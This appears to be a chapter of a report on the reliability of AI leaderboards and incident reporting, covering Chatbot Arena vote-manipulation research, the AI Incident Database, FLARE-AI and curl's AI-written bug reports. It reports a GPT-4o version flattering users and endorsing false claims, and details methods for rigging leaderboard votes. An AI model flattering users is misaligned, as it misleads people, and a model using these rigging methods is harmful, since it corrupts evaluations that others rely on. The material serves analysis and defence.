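Keeping the models anonymous is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on 22 models, with help from the site's developers, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*.

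The easiest way to identify a model was to ask "Who are you?", which revealed its family or developer more than 90% of the time. Arena already discarded votes if an answer named the model, so the researchers also tried a method that didn't need a name. They chose questions in advance, collected 50 answers to each question from every model, and trained a simple program to recognise one target model by its choice of words. With the best questions, the program was right more than 95% of the time for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. Questions about maths or coding, and questions in languages other than English, worked especially well.

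The researchers then added false votes to a copy of the site's past votes. Their simulated attacker voted for the target whenever the program recognised it, and otherwise asked another question without voting.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes needed | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

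The attacker needed few votes but had to ask many questions, because each of the 129 models appears in only about one in 65 pairings.

### What an attack costs

Huang and colleagues put the cost of an attack at

⌈N/m⌉ × u + N × c + d,

where N is the number of actions (questions or votes), m the number that the site allows per account, u the price of an account, c the price of an action and d the cost of building the recognition program. The brackets mean that the number of accounts is rounded up. On a site with no defences, one account would be enough and actions would cost almost nothing, so the attacker would pay only for the program, about $440.

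Requiring a login raises u, limiting activity per account lowers m, and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, raises c. The site could also ignore votes on questions that had already been used. The attacker would then have to prepare the program for each new question, at about $2.20 each. If all 45,000 questions had to be new, moving from second place to first would cost about $99,000. But if the rule covered only questions that led to a vote, the attacker could repeat each question until the target appeared, and would need only 696 new questions, costing about $1,500.

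Developers who want to promote their own models can recognize their models' answers more easily. They can record everything a model writes and search those records for the answer, or hide a statistical watermark in its text. They don't need the recognition program, so making it more expensive wouldn't stop them.

The researchers also looked for voters with unusual preferences. This exposed attackers who voted at random when their target was absent, but not those who voted in line with the public ranking. Publishing slightly wrong scores would expose them too, but it would make the ranking less accurate.

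At the time, Arena had bot protection and limits on use, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. It said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, though a careful attacker would be hard to notice.

### Votes about other models

An attacker can raise a model's rank by voting in matchups that don't include it. Suppose model A is in tenth place, just behind model B. When B is compared with a third model, a vote against B lowers B's score, and enough such votes will put A ahead.

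*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested vote rigging on a record of about 1.7 million past votes. The simulated attacker cast 20,000 rigged votes to promote a target model and always knew which models were answering. Voting only when the target appeared raised it by an average of four places, while voting in every pairing raised it by about ten. In one test, the target rose five or six places even though it never appeared.

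This attack is harder because it requires recognising every model. The researchers' program identified the correct model out of 25 about 79% of the time. In a more realistic simulation with those 25 models, the attack still moved the targeted models up three to five places on average.

Min and colleagues tried several defences. Suspending users who repeatedly abstained removed 80% of the gain from the simpler attack. Looking for unusual voters worked against one version of the new attack until the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, which cut detection to 20% and reduced the gain by less than 15%. A third defence discarded every vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning, but the target model still rose six or seven places.

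This last defence also discards honest votes. If a model has a 25% chance of winning, a quarter of sincere votes should go to it, and the filter would remove them all. The favourites would then look stronger than they are.

### Honest votes on hand-picked questions

People can also rig the ranking using only sincere votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) used a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. In one attack, the researchers asked questions only in a language that the favoured model handled relatively well, and voted for the better answer each time. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th when they added votes on questions in Hungarian. They added up to 10,000 votes for each model, but as few as 500 were enough to change some models' ranks.

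The attacker doesn't need to know which models are answering, and checking individual votes can't expose the attack because each one is genuine. Meriton's invitations had a similar effect on Tripadvisor, where real guests gave honest opinions but the company had chosen which guests to ask.

Fleisig and colleagues also tried adding models. If model A usually beats model C, and C usually beats A's rival B, each extra copy of C gives A another opponent to beat and B another opponent to lose to. Extra candidates can have the same effect in elections that give each candidate points for every rival ranked below them. Kiribati uses such a system for some elections, and the political scientist Benjamin Reilly has documented politicians there nominating extra candidates for this reason.

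Adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised the target model by up to 15 places, though gains of one to seven places were more typical. Combining the copies with hand-picked questions raised one model by 45 places.

The researchers didn't try any of this on the live site. They found that the number of false votes needed to raise a model's rank grows roughly in proportion to the number of real ones. In their data, moving a model up two or three places by strategic voting took fewer than 2,000 votes. The same gain might therefore take up to 100,000 votes in Arena's main text ranking, which has more than five million. Arena's rankings for code and search have only about as many votes as the researchers' data, so they would be much easier to manipulate.

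Arena could group similar questions and give each group equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian questions would have little effect on the ranking. Attackers could respond by choosing a less obvious category. When Fleisig and colleagues sorted questions by traits such as creativity and complexity, the attack still raised a model by up to 14 places. They also tested a scoring rule that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. Under this rule, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

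### Publishing the best of 27

Developers could also improve their scores within Arena's rules, which let them test unreleased models under codenames and see the results before deciding which version to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and the study grew out of their complaint that Arena was showing one of those models too rarely.

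The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much a score depends on luck. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a model with a 17-point lead over another wins only 52% of the votes between them.

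Arena was right about the noise, but a developer who can discard the lower score can publish the one that was higher by chance. The margins of error in this experiment were about 20 points either way. If these were the usual 95% margins, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

The two sides disagreed about how much testing several versions raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues gave a gain of about 100 points for testing ten versions, but elsewhere in their paper they gave about 50 points for testing 20. Arena pointed out that these figures came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

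Arena has the better argument about luck, because new votes correct a lucky score. But developers usually test versions that really differ. Cohere submitted two versions of another model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. If that gap was real, new votes wouldn't remove it. Arena considers such testing a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That depends on whether Arena's voters prefer the model that is best for other purposes.

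Llama 4 gave good reason to doubt the ranking. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in early April 2025, and that users couldn't understand why. The votes were for a special version "optimized for conversationality", not the model Meta had released to users.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's match results, added the public version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

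Developers also receive Arena users' conversations with their models and can use them for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, compared with 23.5% when the mixture had none. Arena objected that the test used 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so it couldn't show what would happen in the live ranking. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but the result still suggests that developers can train models to suit the kinds of questions Arena's users ask.

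### Rules and money in 2026

Arena's rules now address the Llama 4 problem. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, requires a developer who wants a model ranked before release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the version the public will get. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Scores from before a release stay "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, which should correct most scores that were high by luck.

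Developers may still test several versions of a model privately, and Arena shares the results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the rules, admits only models that come from their original developers and are available worldwide. This should make it harder for outsiders to enter many copies, though a developer could still enter several similar models of its own.

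Arena has also become a large business. It raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a statement by its law firm, Cooley. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that it raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by the investment firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures. By then, its annualised revenue had grown from $30 million in January to more than $100 million.

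Constantin (2026) writes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this revenue comes from paid evaluations and that every major AI developer uses the public ranking. The developers in the ranking are natural customers for the paid service, so Arena has a conflict of interest much like Tripadvisor's. Arena publishes its scoring software, so outsiders can check how it calculates scores, but they can't recalculate the whole ranking from the original votes because it publishes only a fraction of its data.

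### Preferred answers and safe answers

Even without manipulation, the ranking would measure which answers people like. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, grew suspicious when a Gemini model ranked far ahead of the others but did worse when he used it himself. He thought Claude 3.5 was among the best models for everyday work, though it ranked much lower. That is one expert's impression, but Arena itself offers a version of the ranking that adjusts for answer length, which can influence votes regardless of what the answers say.

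Popular answers can be seriously unsafe. Someone who wants to stop taking a prescribed drug may prefer an answer that praises the plan as brave to one that urges them to see a doctor. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 gave flattering answers of this kind. A real person who had used the model and honestly liked such an answer could vote for it. A user who asks for help breaking into a neighbour's email account will probably vote for the model that helps over the one that refuses.

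Voters also choose right after reading the answers, before they can find out whether the advice was good. In October 2026 Arena released a separate Alignment Index, intended to measure how AI can depart from human values in real use.

Rare failures would barely change a model's score in the main ranking even if voters recognised every one, just as reports of assault barely change a hotel's average rating. Suppose a model wins half its votes and then starts giving dangerous advice in one answer out of 10,000. If it lost every vote on those answers, its share of wins would fall from 50% to 49.995%, and its score would drop by about 0.03 points.

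## The AI Incident Database, FLARE-AI and reports from ordinary users

Several projects collect the rare, serious failures that barely affect a ranking like Arena's. Two of the best known find these failures in the news, so a journalist has usually done some checking before an entry appears. Reports directly from users could reveal much more, but the public systems designed to pool them are still demos and proposals.

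### How the AI Incident Database decides what goes in

The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, bringing it to incident number 1,618, according to its lead editor, Atherton (2026). Each incident has at least one report, which in this database is a published document such as a news article or a court filing. A second article about the same incident is added as another report under it, so heavy press coverage doesn't inflate the number of incidents.

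The database records allegations, and its editors don't try to establish every fact themselves. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask editors to check whether there was a specific event, whether it involved an AI system, whether the system helped cause the harm, whether anyone was harmed or nearly harmed, and whether at least one source supports the essentials before they add an incident.

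To decide whether an AI caused a harm, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. NHTSA's engineers had data from the cars when they asked a similar question about Teslas, but the database's editors have to rely on articles and filings.

A near miss counts as an incident if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee stopping a victim's transfer to a scammer who cloned a relative's voice. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't count. Neither does a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody acted on, or an outage, even if thousands of people complain about it. When researchers show that an attack would work but nobody has used it, the editors file the case separately as an "issue".

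The guide also ranks sources. Editors should preferably start from a primary document, such as a regulator's notice or court filing, and otherwise from independent reporting. They can use a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. Titles use "allegedly" or "reportedly" while the facts are in dispute, and state a violation outright once a court or regulator has found one.

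These rules make the database hard to flood with fake reports. A forger would have to fool a reporter or file a lawsuit, and both take far more effort than opening an account on Tripadvisor. But honest users face the same obstacle. Someone who stopped taking her medication on a chatbot's advice and fell ill at home may have a transcript and a doctor's letter, but she has no article to submit. Tripadvisor's hotel badges had the same weakness because they relied at least partly on the press.

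The AI Incident Database encourages people to submit an event even if they aren't sure it qualifies, but its staff find most of the material. It names only two incident editors, and credits one of them, Atherton, with 902 new incidents. It credits anonymous submitters with 156.

The database's contents therefore depend partly on what its editors look for. The incidents added between May and July 2026 included a cluster from Kosovo, and Atherton explains that systematic searches and work on older reporting can produce such clusters. A researcher who counted entries by country might conclude that AI harm had suddenly increased in Kosovo.

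### What the editors can't find out

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, reviewed the database when it held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. Some of the difficulties they found arise because editors have to divide events into separate entries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm began to play a role, or when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as a single incident or as a separate incident for each family.

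Repeated failures are also hard to separate into incidents. One entry covers an American investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, because press reports often lack the technical details needed to tell such crashes apart. Popular chatbots make this worse, since even a rare error can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. Some harms may not be visible in any one person's experience. YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the result, but it is hard to say which viewer was harmed.

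Other difficulties would remain however the editors organised the entries. Outsiders often can't learn which model was running or how many people it affected. Developers know more, but their logs may not have captured the relevant exchange, and someone may have deleted or corrupted them. Even a law that forced companies to report would leave gaps. Establishing cause is even harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI.

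Paeth and colleagues conclude that reporting systems should record their uncertainty and carry on, as aviation and cybersecurity do. One classification scheme, which researchers had applied to 188 of the incidents, labels each technical cause as either "known" or "potential" and keeps the passage of text that supports the label. A pooled system could sensibly copy this practice, which also lets an editor upgrade a cause from "potential" to "known" when better evidence arrives, something that isn't possible with an average of star ratings.

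### A monitor without editors

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software instead of editors. The software scans the world's news, groups articles about the same event, and uses AI to write a summary and classify the event as an incident or only a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor is still in beta, and the OECD warns that the contents don't represent its official views.

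The OECD's list covers far more than the AI Incident Database. It had about 16,300 incidents and hazards in July 2026 and about 19,600 by early December, an increase of roughly 22 a day. The AI Incident Database added fewer than two a day between May and July. The comparison is rough, because the OECD figure includes hazards.

Some entries show that the software doesn't check whether a story is true. One from July 2026 has the headline "AI System Claude Fable 5 Leads to Mass Developer Layoffs at Software Company". Its source was a viral Reddit post claiming that an unnamed company had dismissed more than 90% of its developers because Anthropic's model could do most of their work. The monitor described the information as "unverified and anonymous" in its explanation, but still classed the story as an incident because it describes a harm and links it to an AI system.

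Another entry concerns a security flaw that researchers at the company Wiz found in six AI coding assistants. The monitor labelled it an incident, although the summary mentions no attack that used the flaw. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, it would normally be classed as an "issue" rather than an incident.

The monitor does publish its reasoning next to each label, so anyone who opens the Reddit entry can see how weak the evidence is, but people who use only the totals can't. Human editors would have trouble keeping up with that many stories, though. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) also uses language models, to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by risk and severity, because reading them all by hand is becoming impractical. But a person has at least already decided that each of those entries belongs in the database.

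### One form for every developer

A user who wants to report a failure directly has a confusing choice of forms. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine had a way to publish reports, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organisations. The table shows six of the 12, along with FLARE-AI, the system the researchers built in response.

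| Form | Anonymous reports? | Route to publication? | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, harmful content | No | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| OpenAI, security flaws | No | Yes | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, security flaws | Yes | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes | 7 | 19 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | No | No | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, attacks on AI | No | No | 15 | 53 |
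| FLARE-AI | Yes | Depends on the recipient | 6 | 17–30 |

OpenAI designed its harmful-content form for general users as well as developers, and the form offers no anonymity or route to publication. Both developers in the table offer better terms to security researchers, who are more used to dealing with companies.

The forms also omit details that developers need. Anthropic's Claude comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most forms have a field for the model's name but either omit the rest or leave it to a free-text box. Only two have a field for whether the reporter has already made the problem public, which affects how urgently the recipient has to act.

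FLARE-AI tries to replace a dozen forms with one. Between June and August 2025, its creators consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Experts who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted a detailed one. The resulting form has six required fields and shows further questions only when an earlier answer makes them relevant.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence, so a "yes" to the third question stops the submission and directs the person to the proper authorities. In all other cases, the person describes what happened, names the system and selects the kinds of harm involved. FLARE-AI then suggests developers, security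 agencies and databases to send the report to, and the person chooses among them.

The finished report is a structured file that the recipients' software can read. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy, and a reporter can download the file without sending it to anyone. This protects people who don't trust the operator, and it leaves no central list of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. But customers can't look up a product's record on FLARE-AI as they can on a review site, and the public sees a report only if one of the recipients publishes it.

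FLARE-AI was released on 1 July 2026 as a working demo. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it then delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download.

### What the recipients still have to check

FLARE-AI checks very little itself. Contact details are optional because some reporters fear retaliation and others would give up if they had to identify themselves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that anonymity makes it harder to verify a claim or ask a follow-up question. Their design gives recipients only a coded version of the reporter's identity. The code can show, for example, that two reports came from the same email address, but someone filing fake reports from fifty addresses would get fifty different codes.

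The most useful field for checking a report is the optional session identifier, which lets a developer find the conversation in its logs. It is the closest equivalent to a hotel booking number, but it can reveal much more because the log contains the user's messages and the model's answers. Developers asked for something more convenient than a text box, such as an automatically generated link.

However, only the developer can look up the session, so a security agency or incident database that receives the same report has to take the developer's word for what the log contains. The identifier may also lead to the user's account, so a person who withholds their name from FLARE-AI can still be identified by the company they are complaining about. Someone who fears that company will leave the identifier field blank, which makes the report harder to confirm.

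Security researchers also warned that similar reports with slightly different prompts or answers could flood the system. They suggested comparing reports by meaning, since a search for exact copies would miss these variations. The same technique might have caught reworded versions of the letters that overwhelmed the CFPB. But the paper's list of major design changes doesn't include this technique, and the service stores no reports to compare new ones with, so each recipient would have to look for duplicates in its own collection.

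Sending one report to many recipients can also create duplicates. If a user sends the same report to five organisations and three publish it, a researcher who adds up their totals could count it three times. FLARE-AI's format includes a reference number common to all copies, so researchers should be able to avoid this if recipients keep the number.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that without FLARE-AI, reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. With FLARE-AI's single form, a report could reach all of them in minutes, whether it is real or invented. Zhu and colleagues recognise that people could abuse the delivery system, and call for access controls.

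So far, the researchers have tested whether the form is easy to use. They asked security researchers to report real flaws they had found earlier, and fixed problems such as ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options. Because every participant had a real flaw to report, the tests couldn't show how the system handles false reports. The paper describes plans to study how FLARE-AI affects the number of reports and the speed of triage, the first sorting of reports by credibility and urgency, but gives no measure of how many reports are true.

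### A panel for disputed reports

An event at DEF CON 32, a hacker convention, had stricter checks on reports. Hundreds of participants tried to find flaws in an AI model. Longpre and colleagues write that each received a document explaining what the model was for and what was in scope. Participants had to back their reports with statistically valid evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes.

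The document gave the panel a standard for deciding whether a behaviour was a flaw. The statistical evidence mattered because language models can answer the same question differently each time. One bad answer may be a fluke, but if a model fails on 40 of 200 similar questions, the panel can ask someone else to rerun them.

Ordinary users can rarely provide evidence like that. A person harmed by one conversation can't tell how often the model would have failed, and the developer may have changed the model since. Hearing each dispute also takes experts' time. A panel could handle the most serious cases in a public system, but it couldn't read as many complaints as the CFPB receives, which is millions a year.

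Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim set out the choices facing anyone who designs such a system in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). They identify seven dimensions:

- the policy goal
- who submits and who receives reports
- what types of incident count
- whether harm must already have occurred
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether reporters can stay anonymous
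- what happens after a report arrives

Checking whether a report is true would come under what happens afterwards rather than being a separate dimension, but it also depends on the other choices. For example, a compulsory report from a developer can come with logs, while an anonymous one from a user may be impossible to follow up.

### Looking for patterns instead of judging each report

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular AI system report their own experiences. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and acts when certain patterns appear. Acting on patterns avoids having to settle every case.

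In one example, a hospital collects reports about software that writes up doctors' appointments. A single error might be bad luck, but if the software keeps making mistakes in notes on appointments about pregnancy complications, the hospital can warn its maternity staff and tell the software's maker. Such a pattern would be hard to find in the AI Incident Database, because it collects newsworthy events involving any AI system, and most of these errors would never reach a newspaper.

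The administrator could also be the developer or an outside body. A developer knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it can also withhold the results. An outside body can publish them, but it has little information beyond the reports and may run out of money. One outside project, the browser extension UberCheats, no longer exists.

Figures collected by outsiders can still have an effect. FairFare, a tool that gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers, produced statistics that helped drivers organise and contributed to new legislation. Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of recommended YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and found that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

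The paper's main example for AI is the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to the paper, Twitter worked as an accidental reporting system, because likes and retweets showed how many people recognised the problem. Some users complained that the model had become worse at quantitative tasks, and others showed it agreeing that the Earth is flat.

Some users had provoked the model on purpose, in a few cases as a joke. The model did give the answers they posted, so the posts weren't false, and they helped to show what it could do. But they are little help in estimating how often it harmed people who were using it normally. A reporting form should therefore include a question about whether the user was testing the system.

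Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed what they called spiritual delusions, apparently through talking to ChatGPT. Many of these cases had begun weeks before the April update, so withdrawing it could not have fully solved the problem. When Dai and colleagues wrote their paper in June 2025, they knew of no OpenAI blog post that explicitly addressed the delusions, which were probably harder to fix than the flattery. They speculate that Reddit threads and magazine articles were less persuasive because they told individual stories, whereas Twitter posts had shown a pattern. If so, the delusions got a weaker response than the flattery, despite being more serious, because reports of them were less likely to go viral.

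When a system acts on patterns in reports, people have a reason to create those patterns. Dai and colleagues call manipulation "a serious concern" and mention review bombing, in which crowds post hostile reviews to drag down a rating. They also worry that too few people would report at all. They argue that researchers can learn how people behave only by running a real system, and can then adjust the reporting form and the incentives. They see these problems as reasons to design the system carefully, not to abandon it.

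That is a reasonable argument for a trial, but a trial could make the system look more resistant to fake reports than it is. Hotels post fake reviews and credit repair firms flood the CFPB with complaints because they profit from it. A small pilot whose results affect nobody's income would attract few fake reports, so finding few wouldn't show that the system could withstand them later. Researchers could get better evidence by paying people to submit fake reports to the pilot, much as Which? bought fake reviews to test Trustpilot.

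### When is a group reporting too much?

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, presents a statistical test for finding groups that an AI system harms more than others, such as applicants of a certain age whom a bank's software wrongly refuses loans. The test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses or is subject to the system. Unlike the VAERS ratio, which compares reports only with other reports, it requires data on that whole population. A bank has this data about its applicants, but a chatbot's developer may not know its users' age or sex.

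Suppose a group makes up 10% of users but files 17.5% of the reports. It is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. That could mean the system harms its members more often, or only that they are more willing to complain. The authors deal with this by assuming a limit on the difference in willingness:

relative risk ≥ β / b,

where the relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate, β is the factor by which it is over-represented, and b is the most reports it could plausibly file per case of harm, compared with the average. If b is 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. If b could be as high as 1.75, the result is 1, and the reports are no evidence of extra harm.

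The test runs again after every new report and raises an alarm once the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. It was tried on past VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, with 29 groups defined by age and sex and the chance of wrongly flagging any group capped at 10%. One version, which looked for groups over-represented at least twofold, flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May.

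This result was fast and correct, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis because doctors' case reports had first drawn attention to it. An administrator watching a chatbot for hundreds of possible harms would have to run many more tests, and would need more reports before trusting an alarm.

### How false reports break the test

False reports can make b almost any size, because they add to a group's total without any harm behind them. The authors give a second formula that separates true from false reports:

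rate of harm ≥ (β − f) / (h − f),

where h is how often harmed members of the group report and f is how often unharmed members do, each divided by the average reporting rate of the whole population. The formula works only if harmed people are more likely to report than unharmed people. With β = 1.5, h = 2 and f = 1, at least half of the group has suffered harm. If f is really 1.5, the result is zero, so false reports alone could explain the alarm.

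The paper acknowledges that the administrator can't work out f from the reports. In the vaccine trial, it assumed that no group's unharmed members reported at more than twice the average rate, so it looked for twofold over-representation. That assumption may be safe when false reports are mostly honest mistakes, but a forger can choose which group to impersonate and how many reports to file.

When a harm is rare, false reports from a tiny share of users can seriously distort the pool of reports. If a system harms 100 of its million users and half of those 100 report it, there are 50 true reports. If just one in 20,000 of the other users files a false report, there are about 50 false reports as well.

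A forger who wants to frame a system for discrimination needs relatively few reports. Take 1,000 genuine reports, of which 100 come from a group that makes up 10% of users and suffers no more harm than anyone else. Adding 91 false reports in that group's name raises its share to 191 of 1,091, or 17.5%. An administrator who still assumes that b is 1.25 will conclude that the group suffers 40% more harm than average. (Triggering the alarm would take somewhat more than 91, because the test leaves a margin for chance.)

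Hiding real discrimination takes a similar effort. If the group had filed 200 of the 1,000 reports, 143 false reports from people claiming to be outside it would bring its share below 17.5%.

The 10% limit on wrong alarms offers no protection here, because it covers only those that arise by chance. The basic form of the test also assumes that reports arrive independently of each other. That isn't true of an organised campaign, and it isn't quite true of honest users if a news story prompts many of them to report at once.

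Dai and colleagues suggest in their broader proposal that an administrator could verify a sample of the reports. After an alarm, the administrator could sensibly draw that sample from the flagged group. In the example with 91 forgeries, nearly half of the group's reports are false, so checking 20 would probably turn up nine or ten forgeries, if the administrator had transcripts or logs good enough to distinguish them from real reports.

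## curl and the bug bounties: when machines write the reports

A bug bounty is an offer by a company or software project to pay anyone who reports a security fault in its products. Writing a convincing report used to take skill, but language models can now write one in seconds. The recent history of bug bounties is therefore the best record of what happens to an open reporting channel when plausible reports take almost no effort to write.

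The open-source project curl has published much of that history. curl is a program that transfers data over the internet, and there are perhaps 30 billion copies of it in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, has blogged about the project's security reports since the first AI-written ones arrived.

### The first AI-written reports

curl launched its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that receives security reports on behalf of companies and projects. By January 2024 strangers had sent 415 reports and earned more than $70,000. Of those reports, 64 described real security faults and 77 were mostly ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. The other 66% were neither, but the team could usually dismiss them quickly.

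Stenberg also described two recent reports. In one, from autumn 2023, the sender warned that the details of an unannounced security fix had leaked. The sender said they had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and Stenberg soon saw that the report mixed up details of older faults.

The other came on 28 December 2023 from someone with a decent reputation on HackerOne. It was written in good English and included a proposed fix. It described a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes and couldn't find the error. He questioned the sender repeatedly and closed the report that afternoon. The false report wasted more of his time than a badly written one would have, because he couldn't dismiss it on sight.

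He didn't want to reject every report that showed signs of AI, since some people use it to translate or to improve their English.

### Thirty hours or more for one real fault

By May 2025 Stenberg had lost patience. curl began asking everyone who reported through HackerOne whether they had used AI, and banned anyone who sent what he calls "AI slop". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he said the project still hadn't seen a single valid security report made with AI help.

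curl was then receiving about two reports a week, Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, wrote that July. About 20% were AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people worked on each report, for between half an hour and three hours each.

That comes to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report. If one report in 20 is genuine, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability. At the earlier rate of about 15%, it would have spent 10 to 80 hours. Some team members had perhaps three hours a week to work on curl.

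Other people were using AI to find real faults. In his weekly email of 13 December 2025, Stenberg called two of that week's six HackerOne reports clear slop, but said AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. By January he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports, according to a Swedish interview quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Scans with tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to 200 to 300 fixes over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

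### No more rewards, many more reports

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. The bounty had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, but Stenberg suspected that the money was also attracting the slop. HackerOne's figures only partly support him. Reports to curl had risen sharply over the previous year, while reports to other projects that paid, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Something besides money must have made curl a target.

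Reports fell in February, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub, so some senders may not have found the new address. GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, and curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards.

In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the slop was "not a problem anymore", although almost every report now showed signs of AI.

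| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | 415 in total | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day | 15–16% |

The share of valid reports had recovered, but the team still had far more work than in early 2025. At seven reports a week, with 15% valid, it received about one confirmed vulnerability and six other reports. Those six alone were three times as many as it had received in a typical week of early 2025. Many described ordinary bugs worth fixing, but someone still had to check that they weren't vulnerabilities. On one Thursday in May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, which Stenberg said was as many as it had received in two months two years earlier. He was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and for the first time his wife worried about his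 hours.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty. People from more than two dozen other open-source projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain a lot of it. But companies that still paid kept complaining about bad reports, so ending the bounty may well have helped curl too. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) says Apple capped open reports after a flood of unvalidated AI findings. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, October 2026) describes a freeze of Google's bounty for open-source software.

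### True reports that hardly matter

In September 2026 Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's new scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. curl released the fix in October, along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities. Stenberg's running totals imply about 49 vulnerabilities in three releases between June and October, compared with 87 found through the bounty in almost seven years.

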